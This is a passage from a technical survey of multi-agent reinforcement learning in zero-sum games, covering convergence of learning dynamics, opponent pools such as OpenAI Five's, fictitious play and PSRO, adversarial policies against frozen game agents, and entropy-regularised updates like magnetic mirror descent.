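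With multiplicative weights, the average policy achieves an error of order $1/\sqrt{T}$ if the step size is chosen for a known $T$. With a constant step size $\eta$, the standard analysis guarantees only that the error falls to the order of $\eta$, as Cheung points out. A small step therefore helps the average policy, but it does not bring the last policy to equilibrium.

Simulations show the same contrast. In *Actor-Critic Policy Optimization in Partially Observable Multiagent Environments* (2018), two players using a policy gradient method circled the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, while their time-averaged policies converged to it. *Efficient Competitive Self-Play Policy Optimization* (2020) reports similar orbits in matching pennies under mirror descent, the family of methods that includes multiplicative weights.

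Deep learning nevertheless usually keeps the last iterate, the policy held at the end of training. Averaging the weights of two neural networks does not generally average their policies. One alternative is to store many networks and choose one at random for each whole game, but this takes a lot of memory. Another is to train a new network to imitate the average. This is harder in games with many steps, because the average must weight each policy by how often it reaches a given position. Suppose one policy reaches a position in 90% of its games and always attacks there, while another reaches it in 10% and never attacks. The correct average attacks there 90% of the time, but a simple average would attack only 50% of the time.

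Averaging has other drawbacks. Zhang and Stella (2026) note in *Teaching an Old Dynamics New Tricks* that old policies keep influencing the average after the game has changed. Daskalakis and colleagues point out that the usual proof may fail in games with many states, because the return is no longer a simple function of each player's policy parameters. Much of the recent theoretical work is therefore about making the last policy converge.

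### Unequal learning speeds

If one player learns much faster than the other, it can stay close to a best response. The slow player then always faces something close to its worst-case opponent, so improving its return also makes it less exploitable. When both learn at the same speed, a player can improve its return without becoming less exploitable.

Daskalakis and colleagues prove that independent policy gradients work in zero-sum games with many states if one player learns much more slowly than the other. To bring the average error down to $h$, the slow player's learning rate must be proportional to $h^{10.5}$ and the fast player's to $h^6$. For $h = 0.1$, the slow player would learn about 32,000 times more slowly, ignoring constants that depend on the game. The number of episodes needed is polynomial in $1/h$, the size of the game and two measures of its difficulty.

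The theorem has several conditions:

- There are finitely many states and actions, and both players see the whole state.
- The game has some chance of ending at every step.
- Each policy is a table of probabilities, and both players sometimes choose actions at random.
- The players agree in advance on which of them will learn slowly.

The guarantee is also weaker than last-iterate convergence. It limits the average exploitability of the slow player's policies over all episodes, so it applies to a policy picked at random from training but not necessarily to the final one. It does not cover the fast player. To get a robust policy for each side, one could run training twice and swap the roles. Daskalakis and colleagues leave open whether a similar guarantee is possible when the learners have not agreed on different roles, as in ordinary IPPO.

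A smaller change is to have the players alternate updates at equal speed. In matching pennies, if the column player updates against the row player's new policy instead of the old one, the map from old log-odds to new ones preserves area exactly. Near equilibrium this removes the outward drift, but the policies keep cycling. *Solving Zero-Sum Convex Markov Games* (2025) proves that independent policy gradient methods with alternating updates reach an approximate equilibrium in a broad class of games, but the proof requires extra conditions on the shape of the players' objective.

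#### Win or Learn Fast

With Bowling and Veloso's Win or Learn Fast rule (2002), which player learns faster can change during training. A player learns slowly while it is winning and quickly while it is losing. Murphy explains that a player is winning when it earns more against the opponent's current policy than an equilibrium policy would.

In matching pennies, suppose row shows heads with probability $p = 0.6$ and column with probability $q = 0.4$. Row earns $(2p-1)(2q-1) = -0.04$ on average, so it is losing compared with its equilibrium policy, which would earn 0. Row gains by showing heads less often, which moves $p$ back towards 0.5. Column is winning and also gains by showing heads less often, but this moves $q$ farther from 0.5. Throughout the cycle, the losing player moves towards equilibrium while the winning player moves away. If the losing player learns faster than the winning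 player, the path turns inwards towards equilibrium.

For very small steps near equilibrium, each quarter-lap multiplies the distance from equilibrium, measured in log-odds, by $\sqrt{w/\ell}$, where $w$ is the learning rate when winning and $\ell$ the learning rate when losing. If $\ell$ is twice $w$, a full lap shrinks the distance to a quarter. A player that started at 60% heads would then peak at about 52.5% one lap later.

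The proof covers two players with two actions each in a one-shot game, and assumes infinitely small gradient steps. It guarantees that the policies themselves converge but gives no general convergence rate. The rule also requires each player to know an equilibrium policy. A practical version, WoLF-PHC, substitutes the player's own average policy. According to *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026), two WoLF-PHC agents learning rock-paper-scissors against each other converged to the equilibrium, while agents without the variable learning rate did not.

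The rule would be easy to add to PPO as a changing learning rate, but the guarantee would not apply to PPO. In a long game, the agent would also have to use noisy returns to estimate whether it was winning.

### Optimistic updates

Another approach keeps the two learning rates equal and changes the information in each update. An optimistic learner assumes that its next payoffs will resemble its latest ones, so it counts the latest payoffs twice. Let $u_t(a)$ be the payoff of action $a$ at step $t$. Optimistic multiplicative weights then uses

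$$\pi_{t+1}(a) \;\propto\; \pi_t(a)\,\exp\!\big(\eta\,[\,2u_t(a) - u_{t-1}(a)\,]\big)$$

Subtracting the previous payoff removes the extra weight it received one step earlier. If payoffs do not change, the rule is the same as the ordinary one. If an action's payoff is falling, the learner starts moving away from it sooner.

In matching pennies, this small correction makes play spiral inward instead of outward. Near equilibrium with $\eta = 0.1$, the ordinary update raises $D$ by about 1% per step, while the optimistic update lowers it by about 1%, so over a lap $D$ roughly halves instead of almost doubling. In rock-paper-scissors, *GARIP* measured a NashConv of 0.0004 for optimistic mirror descent after 5,000 steps. Ordinary gradient ascent ended at 1.999 in the same test.

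Daskalakis and Panageas (2018), in *Last-Iterate Convergence*, proved that the last policies converge under optimistic multiplicative weights if the equilibrium is unique and the step is small enough. Their proof gives no general convergence rate. Later work showed that, after an initial period, the error falls by a constant factor per step, but that factor depends on the game and could be extremely close to 1. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (2025) proves much better constants when some equilibrium uses every action, even if that equilibrium is not unique.

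Cai and colleagues cite a 2024 proof that, depending on the game, the last policy under optimistic multiplicative weights can take arbitrarily long to approach equilibrium, even though the average policy converges quickly. *When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?* (2026) analyses this problem for games whose equilibrium uses every action. It also relates the KL distance $D$ to exploitability, the total that the two players could gain by switching to best responses. In matching pennies, this total is at most $2\sqrt{D}$, so driving $D$ to zero is enough to make both policies unexploitable.

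Cai and colleagues avoid the slow cases by having each player play the average of an underlying algorithm's policies. The algorithm still needs the payoff its latest policy would have earned against the opponent's latest underlying policy, which the opponent didn't play. The player can calculate this because payoffs are linear in the opponent's policy. For example, if heads earned 0.10 against the opponent's average policy over nine rounds and 0.12 against its average policy over ten, heads would have earned $10 \times 0.12 - 9 \times 0.10 = 0.30$ against the opponent's tenth underlying policy alone.

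When the method is built on optimistic multiplicative weights, the error of the current policies after $T$ rounds falls in proportion to $\log d / T$, where $d$ is the largest number of actions available to a player. The method doesn't require knowing $T$ in advance, but it does require linear payoffs, and a neural network's return is not linear in its weights.

### Learning from sampled payoffs

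Most of these guarantees assume that a player learns the payoff of every action after each round, including those it did not take. An IPPO agent sees only the result of the action it chose. This is called bandit feedback, and it makes convergence much slower because a player must keep trying every action to learn its value, and its estimates for actions it rarely takes are very noisy.

The table compares guarantees for the policies in use after $T$ rounds when both players are learning. It omits logarithmic factors except in the second row.

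| Source | Type of game | What a player observes | Error after $T$ rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daskalakis and Panageas | One-shot | Payoff of every action | Approaches 0, no general rate |
| Cai and colleagues | One-shot | Payoff of every action | $\log d / T$ |
| Cai and colleagues | One-shot | Payoff of its own action | $T^{-1/5}$ |
| Zhang | Many states | State, own action and payoff | $T^{-1/4}$ |

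*Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (Zhang, 2026) gives the last result. Markov games have many states, and the players' actions affect both rewards and the next state. The players learn independently in one continuous run, without observing each other's actions. This setting is much closer to IPPO than matching pennies is. In the best earlier guarantee of this kind, the error shrank slightly more slowly than $T^{-1/9}$ over $T$ rounds. Ignoring constants, reaching an error of 0.1 would take about $10^4$ rounds at the new rate and over $10^9$ at the old one.

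Zhang's method controls non-stationarity in two ways. It holds its estimates of future value fixed until every state has supplied at least one new sample, so the target for a rarely visited state doesn't change on every visit. It also keeps every action's probability above a minimum and adds a penalty that grows as any probability approaches zero. Both the minimum and the penalty shrink as learning progresses. If the opponent's policy stabilises, the learner approaches a best response to it.

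The theorem requires every state to be reachable from every other within a limited expected time, whatever the players do. Both players must also see the full state, which excludes poker. The bound's constants are so large that, at $\gamma = 0.99$ with two actions per player, it stays above the largest possible error for more than two trillion rounds, ignoring unspecified constants and logarithms. As with the earlier bounds on small updates, its rate is more informative than its numerical values for long games.

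Zhang and Stella cite evidence that optimistic methods also perform worse when payoff estimates are noisy, as they are with sampled data. Zhang and Stella's own method adapts Brown–von Neumann–Nash dynamics, an older model from evolutionary game theory. Each update adds probability to every action that earns more than the policy's average, in proportion to the difference, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. This rule can raise an action's probability from zero, which multiplicative weights cannot do because it changes each probability in proportion to its current value.

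Zhang and Stella prove that in one-shot games with noisy payoffs for every action, the sum of squared gains available to a player falls in proportion to $T^{-2/3}$, so the gains fall at about $T^{-1/3}$. The improvement stops at a floor set by the amount of noise. Their neural-network version adapted faster than a leading method based on reference policies when the payoffs changed during training. Like NeuRD, it needs a value for every action, which IPPO's critic does not provide.

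## Training against past opponents, and attacks on the finished agent

Optimistic updates and unequal learning speeds change how an agent learns from its opponent. Another approach leaves the PPO update alone and changes the opponents, usually by saving copies of the agent during training and having it play some of them later. This can keep the agent from forgetting how to beat old strategies, but some agents trained this way have lost most of their games to attackers trained specifically to beat them.

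### How an agent forgets

Suppose an agent in rock-paper-scissors trains only against its latest opponent and always learns the best response. The first opponent always plays rock, so the agent learns to play paper. A copy of the agent then becomes the opponent, so the agent learns scissors, and after that rock. Each policy always beats the one before it, but the scissors player always loses to the original rock player, which the agent could beat one step earlier.

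Suppose the agent has learned to play paper and then faces rock and paper equally often. Paper earns ½ per round on average, scissors earns 0 and rock loses ½. The agent keeps playing paper, so it can still beat rock.

PPO's small updates make these switches gradual but do not prevent the forgetting. Hernandez and colleagues trained a PPO agent against the latest version of itself, and it kept cycling. The cycle disappeared when they drew opponents evenly from the agent's whole history.

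A pool of past opponents also reduces non-stationarity. If each game's opponent is drawn uniformly from 99 saved policies, adding one more changes the opponent distribution by a total variation distance of 1/100. If returns lie between −1 and 1, the average return of any fixed policy then changes by at most 0.02. Unlike the earlier bound on small updates, this one does not grow with game length, because the opponent's policy stays the same throughout each game. *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (2026) uses a pool for this reason. Its opponent distribution is "piecewise stationary", meaning it stays fixed until the pool changes.

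The drawback is that many saved opponents are no longer useful. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that agents waste time on past versions that are too weak or too strong to learn from. Designers therefore have to choose how far back to sample.

### Sampling windows

In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues used PPO with ε = 0.2 to train pairs of simulated robots, either two-legged humanoids or four-legged "ants". There were four contests:

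- In Run to Goal, two robots race past each other to opposite goals.
- In You Shall Not Pass, one robot tries to cross a line while the other blocks it.
- In Sumo, each robot tries to knock the other down or push it out of a ring.
- In Kick and Defend, one robot takes a penalty kick and the other keeps goal.

When ants in Run to Goal trained against the latest version of their opponent, one became stronger early on and the other never recovered. Training against random past versions was more stable.

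Bansal and colleagues then compared four sampling windows in Sumo by training one agent with each window and playing the agents against one another at many points in training. The table shows each agent's average results against the other three, and the remainder are draws.

| Opponents during training | Humanoid wins | Humanoid losses | Ant wins | Ant losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest version only | 25% | 53% | 34% | 41% |
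| Latest 20% of history | 40% | 40% | 36% | 42% |
| Latest 50% of history | 63% | 17% | 36% | 41% |
| Whole history | 35% | 54% | 50% | 32% |

Training only against the latest version gave the lowest win rate for both bodies, but the best window differed between them. Bansal and colleagues suggest that an untrained ant is still a reasonable opponent in a small ring, whereas an untrained humanoid falls over within a few steps, so an agent learns very little from games against early humanoids.

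With only one agent per window, some of these differences may be due to chance. The results also show only how four related agents fared against one another. As *DiffFP* (2025) points out, the study did not measure exploitability.

### OpenAI Five

The largest test of PPO with past opponents was OpenAI Five, a system for Dota 2, a video game between two teams of five. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes ten months of training in which copies of one policy network controlled every hero. The agent played against its latest version in 80% of games and against older versions in the other 20%. Playing older versions was meant to prevent "strategy collapse", in which an agent forgets all but the narrow set of strategies it needs to beat its immediate predecessor.

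Every ten iterations, the current policy joined the pool. Each of the $N$ past versions had a score $q_i$, and the system chose version $i$ with probability $p_i$ proportional to $e^{q_i}$. A new version started with the highest score in the pool. Whenever the current agent beat version $i$, the system updated that version's score:

$$q_i \leftarrow q_i - \frac{0.01}{N p_i}$$

A loss left the score unchanged. Because the update divides by $p_i$, if the agent beats version $i$ with probability $w_i$, that version's score falls by an average of $0.01\,w_i/N$ per game against the pool, however often it plays. Versions that the agent always beats gradually drop out of use, while those that still often beat it remain.

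In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat the world champions, Team OG, by two games to none. OpenAI then let the public play it for four days, partly to see whether unusual strategies could beat it consistently. It won 99.4% of 7,257 games, or about 99.0% excluding the 3,140 games that the human players abandoned. Twenty-nine of the 3,193 teams beat it at least once.

These results show that PPO with a mixture of current and past opponents can produce an agent that very few people can beat. Berner and colleagues do not report a comparable run without past opponents, so it is unclear how much those opponents contributed. The public matches also tested the agent less severely than would an attacker that can play millions of games against a fixed policy.

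Berner and colleagues also provide rare evidence on reusing data when the opponents are learning. In smaller runs covering early training, using each sample two or three times on average could halve the speed of learning. At an average of about six uses, the agent never became competent. This resembles the harm that extra epochs did to StarCraft teams. However, the researchers increased reuse by running fewer games at once, so the data was also less varied.

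### Newer opponent pools

Training against a pool of past opponents does not always help. In *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026), a study of a card game, PPO trained against its current self won 90.1%, 64.8% and 43.5% of games in three tests. PPO trained against opponents from earlier in training won 88.7%, 61.6% and 40.6%. The paper suggests that older opponents weakened the learning signal when training time was short, though they might improve robustness in longer runs.

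*ShuttleArena* (2026), which trains PPO agents to play simulated badminton, started with an opponent pool that favoured recent versions of the agent. Performance tended to level off after about 3 million steps, perhaps because the agent was overfitting to a narrow style of play. Training then continued for another 3 million steps with more of the older versions as opponents.

Some pools also include agents from other training runs. In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), 75% of opponents were past versions of the learning agent, and the rest came from a fixed set of 20 policies. Four of these had learned only to minimise lap time, and the other 16 came from different stages of a four-agent IPPO run.

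McDonald, Tsang and Kerr (2026), in *FootsiesGym*, compared PPO with and without a pool in a simple fighting game. They used prioritised fictitious self-play, which favours past opponents that the agent often loses to. The agent played itself in 80% of games and one of up to 16 saved versions in the rest. They weighted each saved version by $\sqrt{1-w}$, where $w$ is the agent's probability of beating it, so a version that the agent beat 36% of the time appeared twice as often as one it beat 84% of the time.

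Over five runs per method, agents trained with the pool of past opponents beat those trained without it on average. But when McDonald and colleagues trained new PPO agents to attack the finished policies, they found no significant difference in exploitability. One of the methods without a pool used the same learning rate, clipping range and entropy schedule as the pool method, so the comparison is fairly direct. However, they tuned all the methods only lightly and could have missed a small difference.

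### Fictitious play and NFSP

Fictitious play, which Brown introduced in 1951, is an older and more systematic way to use past opponents. Each player repeats three steps:

1. Calculate the average of all the strategies the opponent has played so far.
2. Find a best response to that average.
3. Play that response, which then becomes part of the player's own history.

Suppose both players in rock-paper-scissors start with rock and change their action only when another would do strictly better against the opponent's past play. They play rock once, then paper 3 times, scissors 6 times, rock 9 times and paper 12 times. The exploitability of their average strategy falls from 1 after the first round to 0.5 after 4 rounds, 0.3 after 10 and 0.16 after 31. But each player's latest strategy is always a single action, so its exploitability stays at 1.

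The same problem can affect a neural network trained against its past versions. Against an even mix of rock, paper and scissors, every policy earns 0 on average, so training doesn't push the agent towards playing randomly. A pool of past opponents can contain a good mixture of strategies even if the newest network is easy to exploit.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games* (Heinrich and Silver, 2016) introduced neural fictitious self-play (NFSP), which adapts fictitious play to neural networks. Each agent has two networks. The first learns a best response to the other agents by reinforcement learning. The second learns to imitate the first network's behaviour over the whole of training, so it represents the agent's average strategy.

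At the start of each game, the agent chooses the best-response network with probability 0.1 and the average network otherwise. It stores everything that happens in a memory for the best-response network, and it stores its own actions in a second memory only when it is using the best-response network. In tests on Leduc poker, a small game with six cards, the first memory held the most recent 200,000 steps. The second held 2 million examples, selected so that every past example was equally likely to remain.

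The second network approached an equilibrium in Leduc poker, and its exploitability fell to 0.06. Training diverged when Heinrich and Silver replaced the second memory with one that kept only recent behaviour. Progress stalled when agents used the best-response network in half of their games instead of a tenth.

NFSP needs two networks and two large memories for each agent. Its best-response network uses Q-learning, which can learn from data that older policies generated. PPO discards its data after each update, so replacing Q-learning with PPO would require many more new games.

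### Double oracle and PSRO

Double oracle gives past strategies unequal weights. It starts with a few strategies for each player and repeats the following steps:

1. Find a Nash equilibrium of the small game that allows only those strategies.
2. For each player, find a best response to that equilibrium among all the strategies in the full game.
3. Add the new strategies to the small game, or stop if neither player can gain.

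If each player in rock-paper-scissors starts with only rock, the best response is paper, so the algorithm adds it. With rock and paper available, both players choose paper at equilibrium, so the algorithm adds scissors, which beats paper. The equilibrium is then to play each strategy a third of the time. No strategy gains anything against that mix, so the algorithm stops. It finds the exact equilibrium after adding two strategies, whereas fictitious play only approaches it. But the algorithm had to add every strategy in the game, which would be impossible in a large game.

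*A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) introduced policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which replace the exact best response with reinforcement learning. Each player has a growing set of trained networks, and each new network trains against a fixed mixture of the opponent's earlier ones. The networks then play one another to fill in a table of average payoffs, which PSRO uses to choose the next mixture.

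Different mixtures give different algorithms. Putting all the weight on the opponent's current, still-changing policy gives independent learning, as in IPPO. Equal weights on all earlier policies give fictitious play, and the weights of a Nash equilibrium give double oracle.

PSRO can use PPO to train each network because each one faces a fixed mixture of opponents. However, every new network needs its own training run and may have to relearn basic skills. The payoff table also grows quickly, since $n$ players with $K$ policies each require $K^n$ entries. Two players with 10 policies each need 100 entries, and adding one policy to each side means estimating 21 more.

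Lanctot and colleagues also built a faster approximation, deep cognitive hierarchies (DCH), which trains a fixed number of levels in parallel. Each level learns to respond to the levels below it, and DCH does not need the full payoff table.

In Leduc poker, PSRO and DCH reduced exploitability faster than NFSP at first, but NFSP eventually reached lower exploitability. Lanctot and colleagues think NFSP did better in the end because it learns an average for each situation, while PSRO and DCH choose one whole policy for each game. PSRO and DCH won more against fixed opponents, perhaps because they had learned to take advantage of weak play.

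### Overfitting to a training partner

Two agents that learn together can come to depend on each other's habits. To measure this, Lanctot and colleagues trained several pairs of independent learners with identical settings but different random seeds, then matched the first player from one run with the second player from another. The learners used Reactor, not PPO.

In one test, two agents in a small maze each earned a point whenever they tagged the other with a laser. The table shows their average combined score.

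| Map | With own partner | With a partner from another run | Loss | Loss with DCH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| small2 | 30.44 | 20.03 | 34% | 6% |
| small3 | 23.06 | 9.06 | 61% | 13% |
| small4 | 20.15 | 5.71 | 72% | 15% |

The losses here are calculated from the average scores. For small3, Lanctot and colleagues report losses of 62.5% and 8.2%, which differ slightly from the losses their averages give.

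The loss was greatest on the largest map, where agents could see the least of their surroundings. Agents lost almost nothing in two other tasks, collecting apples and finding a path. Laser tag is not a zero-sum game, because players lose no points when tagged, so the lower scores mean that unfamiliar pairs tagged each other less often in total, not that one player beat the other.

DCH greatly reduced the loss on all three maps. But in the path-finding task, partners from the same run scored lower with DCH (90.15) than with independent learning (108.73). Keeping only the newest DCH policy, instead of the whole mixture, increased the loss to 14.7% on small2 and 27% on small3, but reduced it to 11.8% on small4.

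The collapse was more severe in *Territory Paint Wars*, a zero-sum game in which two PPO agents with separate networks paint squares on a grid. One agent won 73.5% of its test games against a random opponent after 8,000 training games, but only 21.6% after 12,000.

The final pair is not a Nash equilibrium, although the paper describes it as one. The game is symmetric, so an equilibrium policy would at least break even on average against any opponent. With a win scored as 1 and a loss as −1, this agent lost an average of about 0.55 per game to random play, so its exploitability was at least about 0.55, ignoring sampling error.

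Replacing the learning opponent with a random player in 20% of games raised the average win rate after 12,000 games to 77.1% over ten runs, ranging from 55.7% to 93.9%. The evidence of collapse without these games comes from a single run. The agents were tested against the same random player used in training, so the result does not show that they became more robust in general.

*Alpha-Kitten* (2026) compared several ways of choosing opponents for self-play in a card game. The agents that played the largest known share of their training games against fixed opponents, almost 60% late in training, did best against a random player, a hand-written program and two language models. Yet they finished near the bottom when the trained agents played one another. Beating outside opponents can therefore require different training from beating other trained agents.

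Agents trained against too few fixed opponents can fail against new ones. In *PoolFlip* (2025), a simulated contest for control of computer systems, PPO defenders learned to beat one scripted attacker but usually failed against others. Training against each attacker in turn could also cause abrupt changes of strategy. The proposed remedy is a version of PSRO that trains defenders against a mixture of attackers.

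### Attacks on frozen agents

A policy can do well against its whole training history and still have serious weaknesses. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) showed this in *Adversarial Policies* by attacking robots that Bansal and colleagues had trained for 680 million to 1.36 billion steps against randomly chosen past versions of their opponents. Gleave and colleagues froze the robots' policies and used PPO to train new opponents against them for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many.

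Freezing the victim removes the non-stationarity. Like an IPPO agent, the attacker faces an average over its opponent's possible actions, but the victim's policy does not change as the attacker improves, so the attacker has an ordinary single-agent learning problem. It can learn by playing against the victim, without access to the victim's weights.

In You Shall Not Pass, the attacking blocker won 86% of games, compared with 47% for the blocker that had trained alongside the victim, a runner. The attacker never stood up. It lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without being touched.

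Blockers that moved randomly or not at all won less than 1% of games, so not just any unfamiliar opponent confuses the victim. To test whether the attacker's posture caused the falls, Gleave and colleagues "masked" the victim by replacing its view of the opponent's position with a typical starting position. The table shows how often each blocker won.

| Victim | Original blocker wins | Attacker wins |
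|---|---|---|
| Normal | 47% | 86% |
| Masked | 78% | at most 1% |
| Retrained against both blockers | 57% | about 10% |

Masking made the victim worse against its usual opponent, but the masked victim won 99% of games against the attacker, which shows that the attacker had been winning mainly by influencing what the victim observed.

Retraining the victim against the attacker reduced the attacker's win rate from 87% to about 10%. A victim retrained against only the attacker could no longer play well against the original blocker, though training against both opponents limited this damage. Retraining also made the victim harder to confuse, but Gleave and colleagues then trained new attackers that won at least as often as the first by lying on the ground and tripping the victim.

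The attacks' success varied. In Sumo, where falling over loses the game, the humanoid attackers won 88%, 62% and 45% of games against three victims. The attackers that won 62% and 45% did worse than existing opponents. Attacks on the ants were weak. Gleave and colleagues suggest that victims are more vulnerable when they observe more of the opponent's joints, but humanoids also fall more easily than ants, so the comparison does not isolate the cause.

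The attackers used PPO with the standard ε of 0.2, so small updates were enough to find these weaknesses. During the original training, each robot learned against earlier versions of one opponent, and the pair may have reached a point where no small change helped either of them. A new attacker starts instead with a random policy, so it can find strategies that the pair never tried.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) showed that similar attacks beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program trained by self-play and tree search instead of PPO. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tried three defences and found that new attackers could overcome all of them.

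*Reinforcement Learning: From Algorithms to Foundation Models* (2026) describes using PPO to attack Street Fighter agents. The attackers won about 99% of the time against a PPO agent that had trained only against the game's built-in characters. PSRO and league training, in which several agents learn to beat different members of a group, generally produced agents that were harder to exploit, but the attackers still found weaknesses in them.

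Attacks are harder to interpret outside zero-sum games. In a cooperative task, an adversary can lower its partner's score just by sabotaging their shared work, which reveals little about the partner's skill. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) proposes a training method that prevents this sabotage.

### What a failed attack can show

A trained attacker gives only a lower bound on a policy's exploitability, so an attack may fail because of the attacker's algorithm, starting point or training budget rather than because the policy is hard to exploit.

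In the Go experiments, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training a victim and an attacker for nine rounds. In three of the rounds, the attacker did relatively poorly against the victim it had trained on, but the final attacker beat the victims from all nine rounds. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the three earlier attackers had become stuck during training, and that their victims were no more robust than the last victim.

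Attacks that miss a policy's worst weakness can also make comparisons misleading. Suppose policies A and B have exploitabilities of 0.5 and 0.3. If attackers win an average of 0.2 per game against A and 0.25 against B, A will look safer even though it is more exploitable. This could happen if A's weakness is larger but harder to find.

*FootsiesGym* shows how an attacker might miss such a weakness. One of the game's strongest moves requires a player to hold the attack button for 15 steps and then release it while moving forwards or backwards. Three of the six available actions hold the button, and two complete the move, so a random player performs it from a given moment with probability

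$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{15} \times \tfrac{1}{3} \approx 0.00001$$

The trained agents almost never used this move. The attackers used the same PPO settings as one group of these agents, which had learned the move but soon abandoned it. The attackers could therefore have missed a weakness that only this move exposes.

Researchers can learn more from a failed attack if they first test the attacker in games where the exact exploitability is known. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues did this in *Approximate Exploitability* (2020) with an attacker that combines reinforcement learning and search. Its results converged to the exact exploitability in small games. In larger games, it beat both weak and strong agents, including a version of AlphaZero, a self-play system for board games.

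It also helps to train several attackers from different starting points, include ones that have beaten similar victims, and train them all for longer than seems necessary. Exploitability depends on the best possible opponent, so the strongest attacker gives a more useful estimate than the average one. If many varied attackers fail against one policy but quickly beat others, that is good evidence that the first policy is harder to attack with those methods and budgets.

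## Entropy bonuses and the measured exploitability of PPO

An entropy bonus changes an agent's objective by adding a reward for keeping its policy random, unlike a pool of past opponents, which changes whom the agent plays. PPO has always had this option, but single-agent work usually sets the bonus close to zero. In a zero-sum game, a larger bonus can make the policies of two learning agents spiral inward instead of outward, though they may then settle some distance from equilibrium.

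### Magnetic mirror descent

Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria, and Two-Player Zero-Sum...*, study a learning rule that separates the bonus from the limit on step size. Under magnetic mirror descent (MMD), an agent with policy $\pi_t$ picks as its next policy the $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[q_t(a)] \;-\; \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\rho) \;-\; \frac{1}{\eta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_t)$$

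Here $q_t(a)$ is the expected return of action $a$ under the players' current policies. The middle term pulls the agent towards a reference policy $\rho$, the "magnet", with strength $\alpha$. The last term is the familiar penalty on distance from the current policy, with step size $\eta$. The exact solution is

$$\pi_{t+1}(a) \;\propto\; \big[\pi_t(a)\,\rho(a)^{\alpha\eta}\,e^{\eta q_t(a)}\big]^{1/(1+\alpha\eta)}$$

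With $\alpha = 0$, this is the multiplicative-weights update that spirals outward in matching pennies.

Each term has a counterpart in PPO, as Rudolph and colleagues point out.

| Purpose | MMD | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the return | Expected value of the actions | Probability ratio times advantage |
| Keep the policy random | KL divergence from $\rho$ | Entropy bonus |
| Limit the step | KL divergence from the current policy | Clipping, learning rate and number of epochs |

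The match in the middle row is exact when $\rho$ is uniform. With $d$ actions, the KL divergence from the uniform policy is $\ln d$ minus the policy's entropy, so penalising it with weight $\alpha$ is the same as adding an entropy bonus with coefficient $\alpha$. The match in the last row is much looser, because MMD has a single step size, while the size of a PPO update depends on several settings and on how far the ratios move outside the clipping range.

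Sokota and colleagues prove that MMD's last-iterate policies converge in one-shot zero-sum games when both players update simultaneously with the same step size $\eta \le \alpha/L^2$, where $L$ is the largest absolute payoff. The KL divergence from the limit then shrinks by a factor of at least $1+\eta\alpha$ per step. For games with many steps, the proof covers a version that treats a player's plan for the whole game as one object. PPO is closer to a version that applies the rule separately at each decision. That version has no such proof, but it converged in all four small games they tested.

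### How the pull damps the cycle

In the earlier matching-pennies example, the row player showed heads 60% of the time and the column player 50%. One update with $\eta = 0.1$ raised $D$, the KL distance from equilibrium, from 0.0204 to 0.0206. With an added pull of $\alpha = 0.2$ towards the uniform policy for both players, the same update lowers $D$ to 0.0198.

Near equilibrium, the log-odds of heads for row ($a$) and column ($b$) now change as follows:

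$$a' = \frac{a + \eta b}{1+\eta\alpha}, \qquad b' = \frac{b - \eta a}{1+\eta\alpha}$$

The numerators are the old rotation, which lengthens the distance from equilibrium slightly. The denominator shortens it. Together, they multiply the distance at each step by

$$\frac{\sqrt{1+\eta^2}}{1+\eta\alpha}$$

For $\alpha$ below 1, this factor is less than 1 when $\eta < 2\alpha/(1-\alpha^2)$, and this bound is roughly $2\alpha$ when $\alpha$ is small. The table shows the distance after one lap as a multiple of the starting distance.

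| Pull $\alpha$ | $\eta = 0.1$ (63 steps per lap) | $\eta = 0.05$ (126 steps per lap) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.37 | 1.17 |
| 0.02 | 1.21 | 1.03 |
| 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| 0.2 | 0.39 | 0.33 |

Small updates help two opponents settle if something else pulls them towards equilibrium. Without that pull, smaller steps only slow the outward drift. Over each lap around the equilibrium, the drift multiplies their distance from it by about $e^{\pi\eta}$ and the pull multiplies it by about $e^{-2\pi\alpha}$. Shrinking $\eta$ weakens the drift but leaves the pull per lap almost unchanged, so with small enough steps the pull can outweigh the drift.

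A weak pull works slowly, however. The fastest choice in this game is $\eta = \alpha$, which is also the largest step the theorem allows. $D$ then falls by a factor of $1+\alpha^2$ per step, so a tenfold reduction takes about 230 steps at $\alpha = 0.1$ and about 23,000 at $\alpha = 0.01$.

These values of $\alpha$ do not translate directly into PPO settings. Many PPO implementations, including the one Rudolph and colleagues used, rescale each batch of advantages to a standard deviation of 1. If the original standard deviation was 0.5, an entropy coefficient of 0.1 acts like a coefficient of 0.05 in the game's own payoff units. The same coefficient can therefore have a much stronger effect in one game than in another.

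### What a fixed pull costs

Matching pennies flatters this method because its equilibrium is the uniform policy. Suppose instead that row wins 2 rather than 1 when both players show heads. At equilibrium, both players now show heads 40% of the time. With a uniform reference policy, MMD settles at these policies:

| Pull $\alpha$ | Row's heads | Column's heads | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
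| 0.05 | 40.4% | 39.6% | 0.008 |
| 0.2 | 41.8% | 38.7% | 0.032 |
| 1 | 48.9% | 39.1% | 0.098 |

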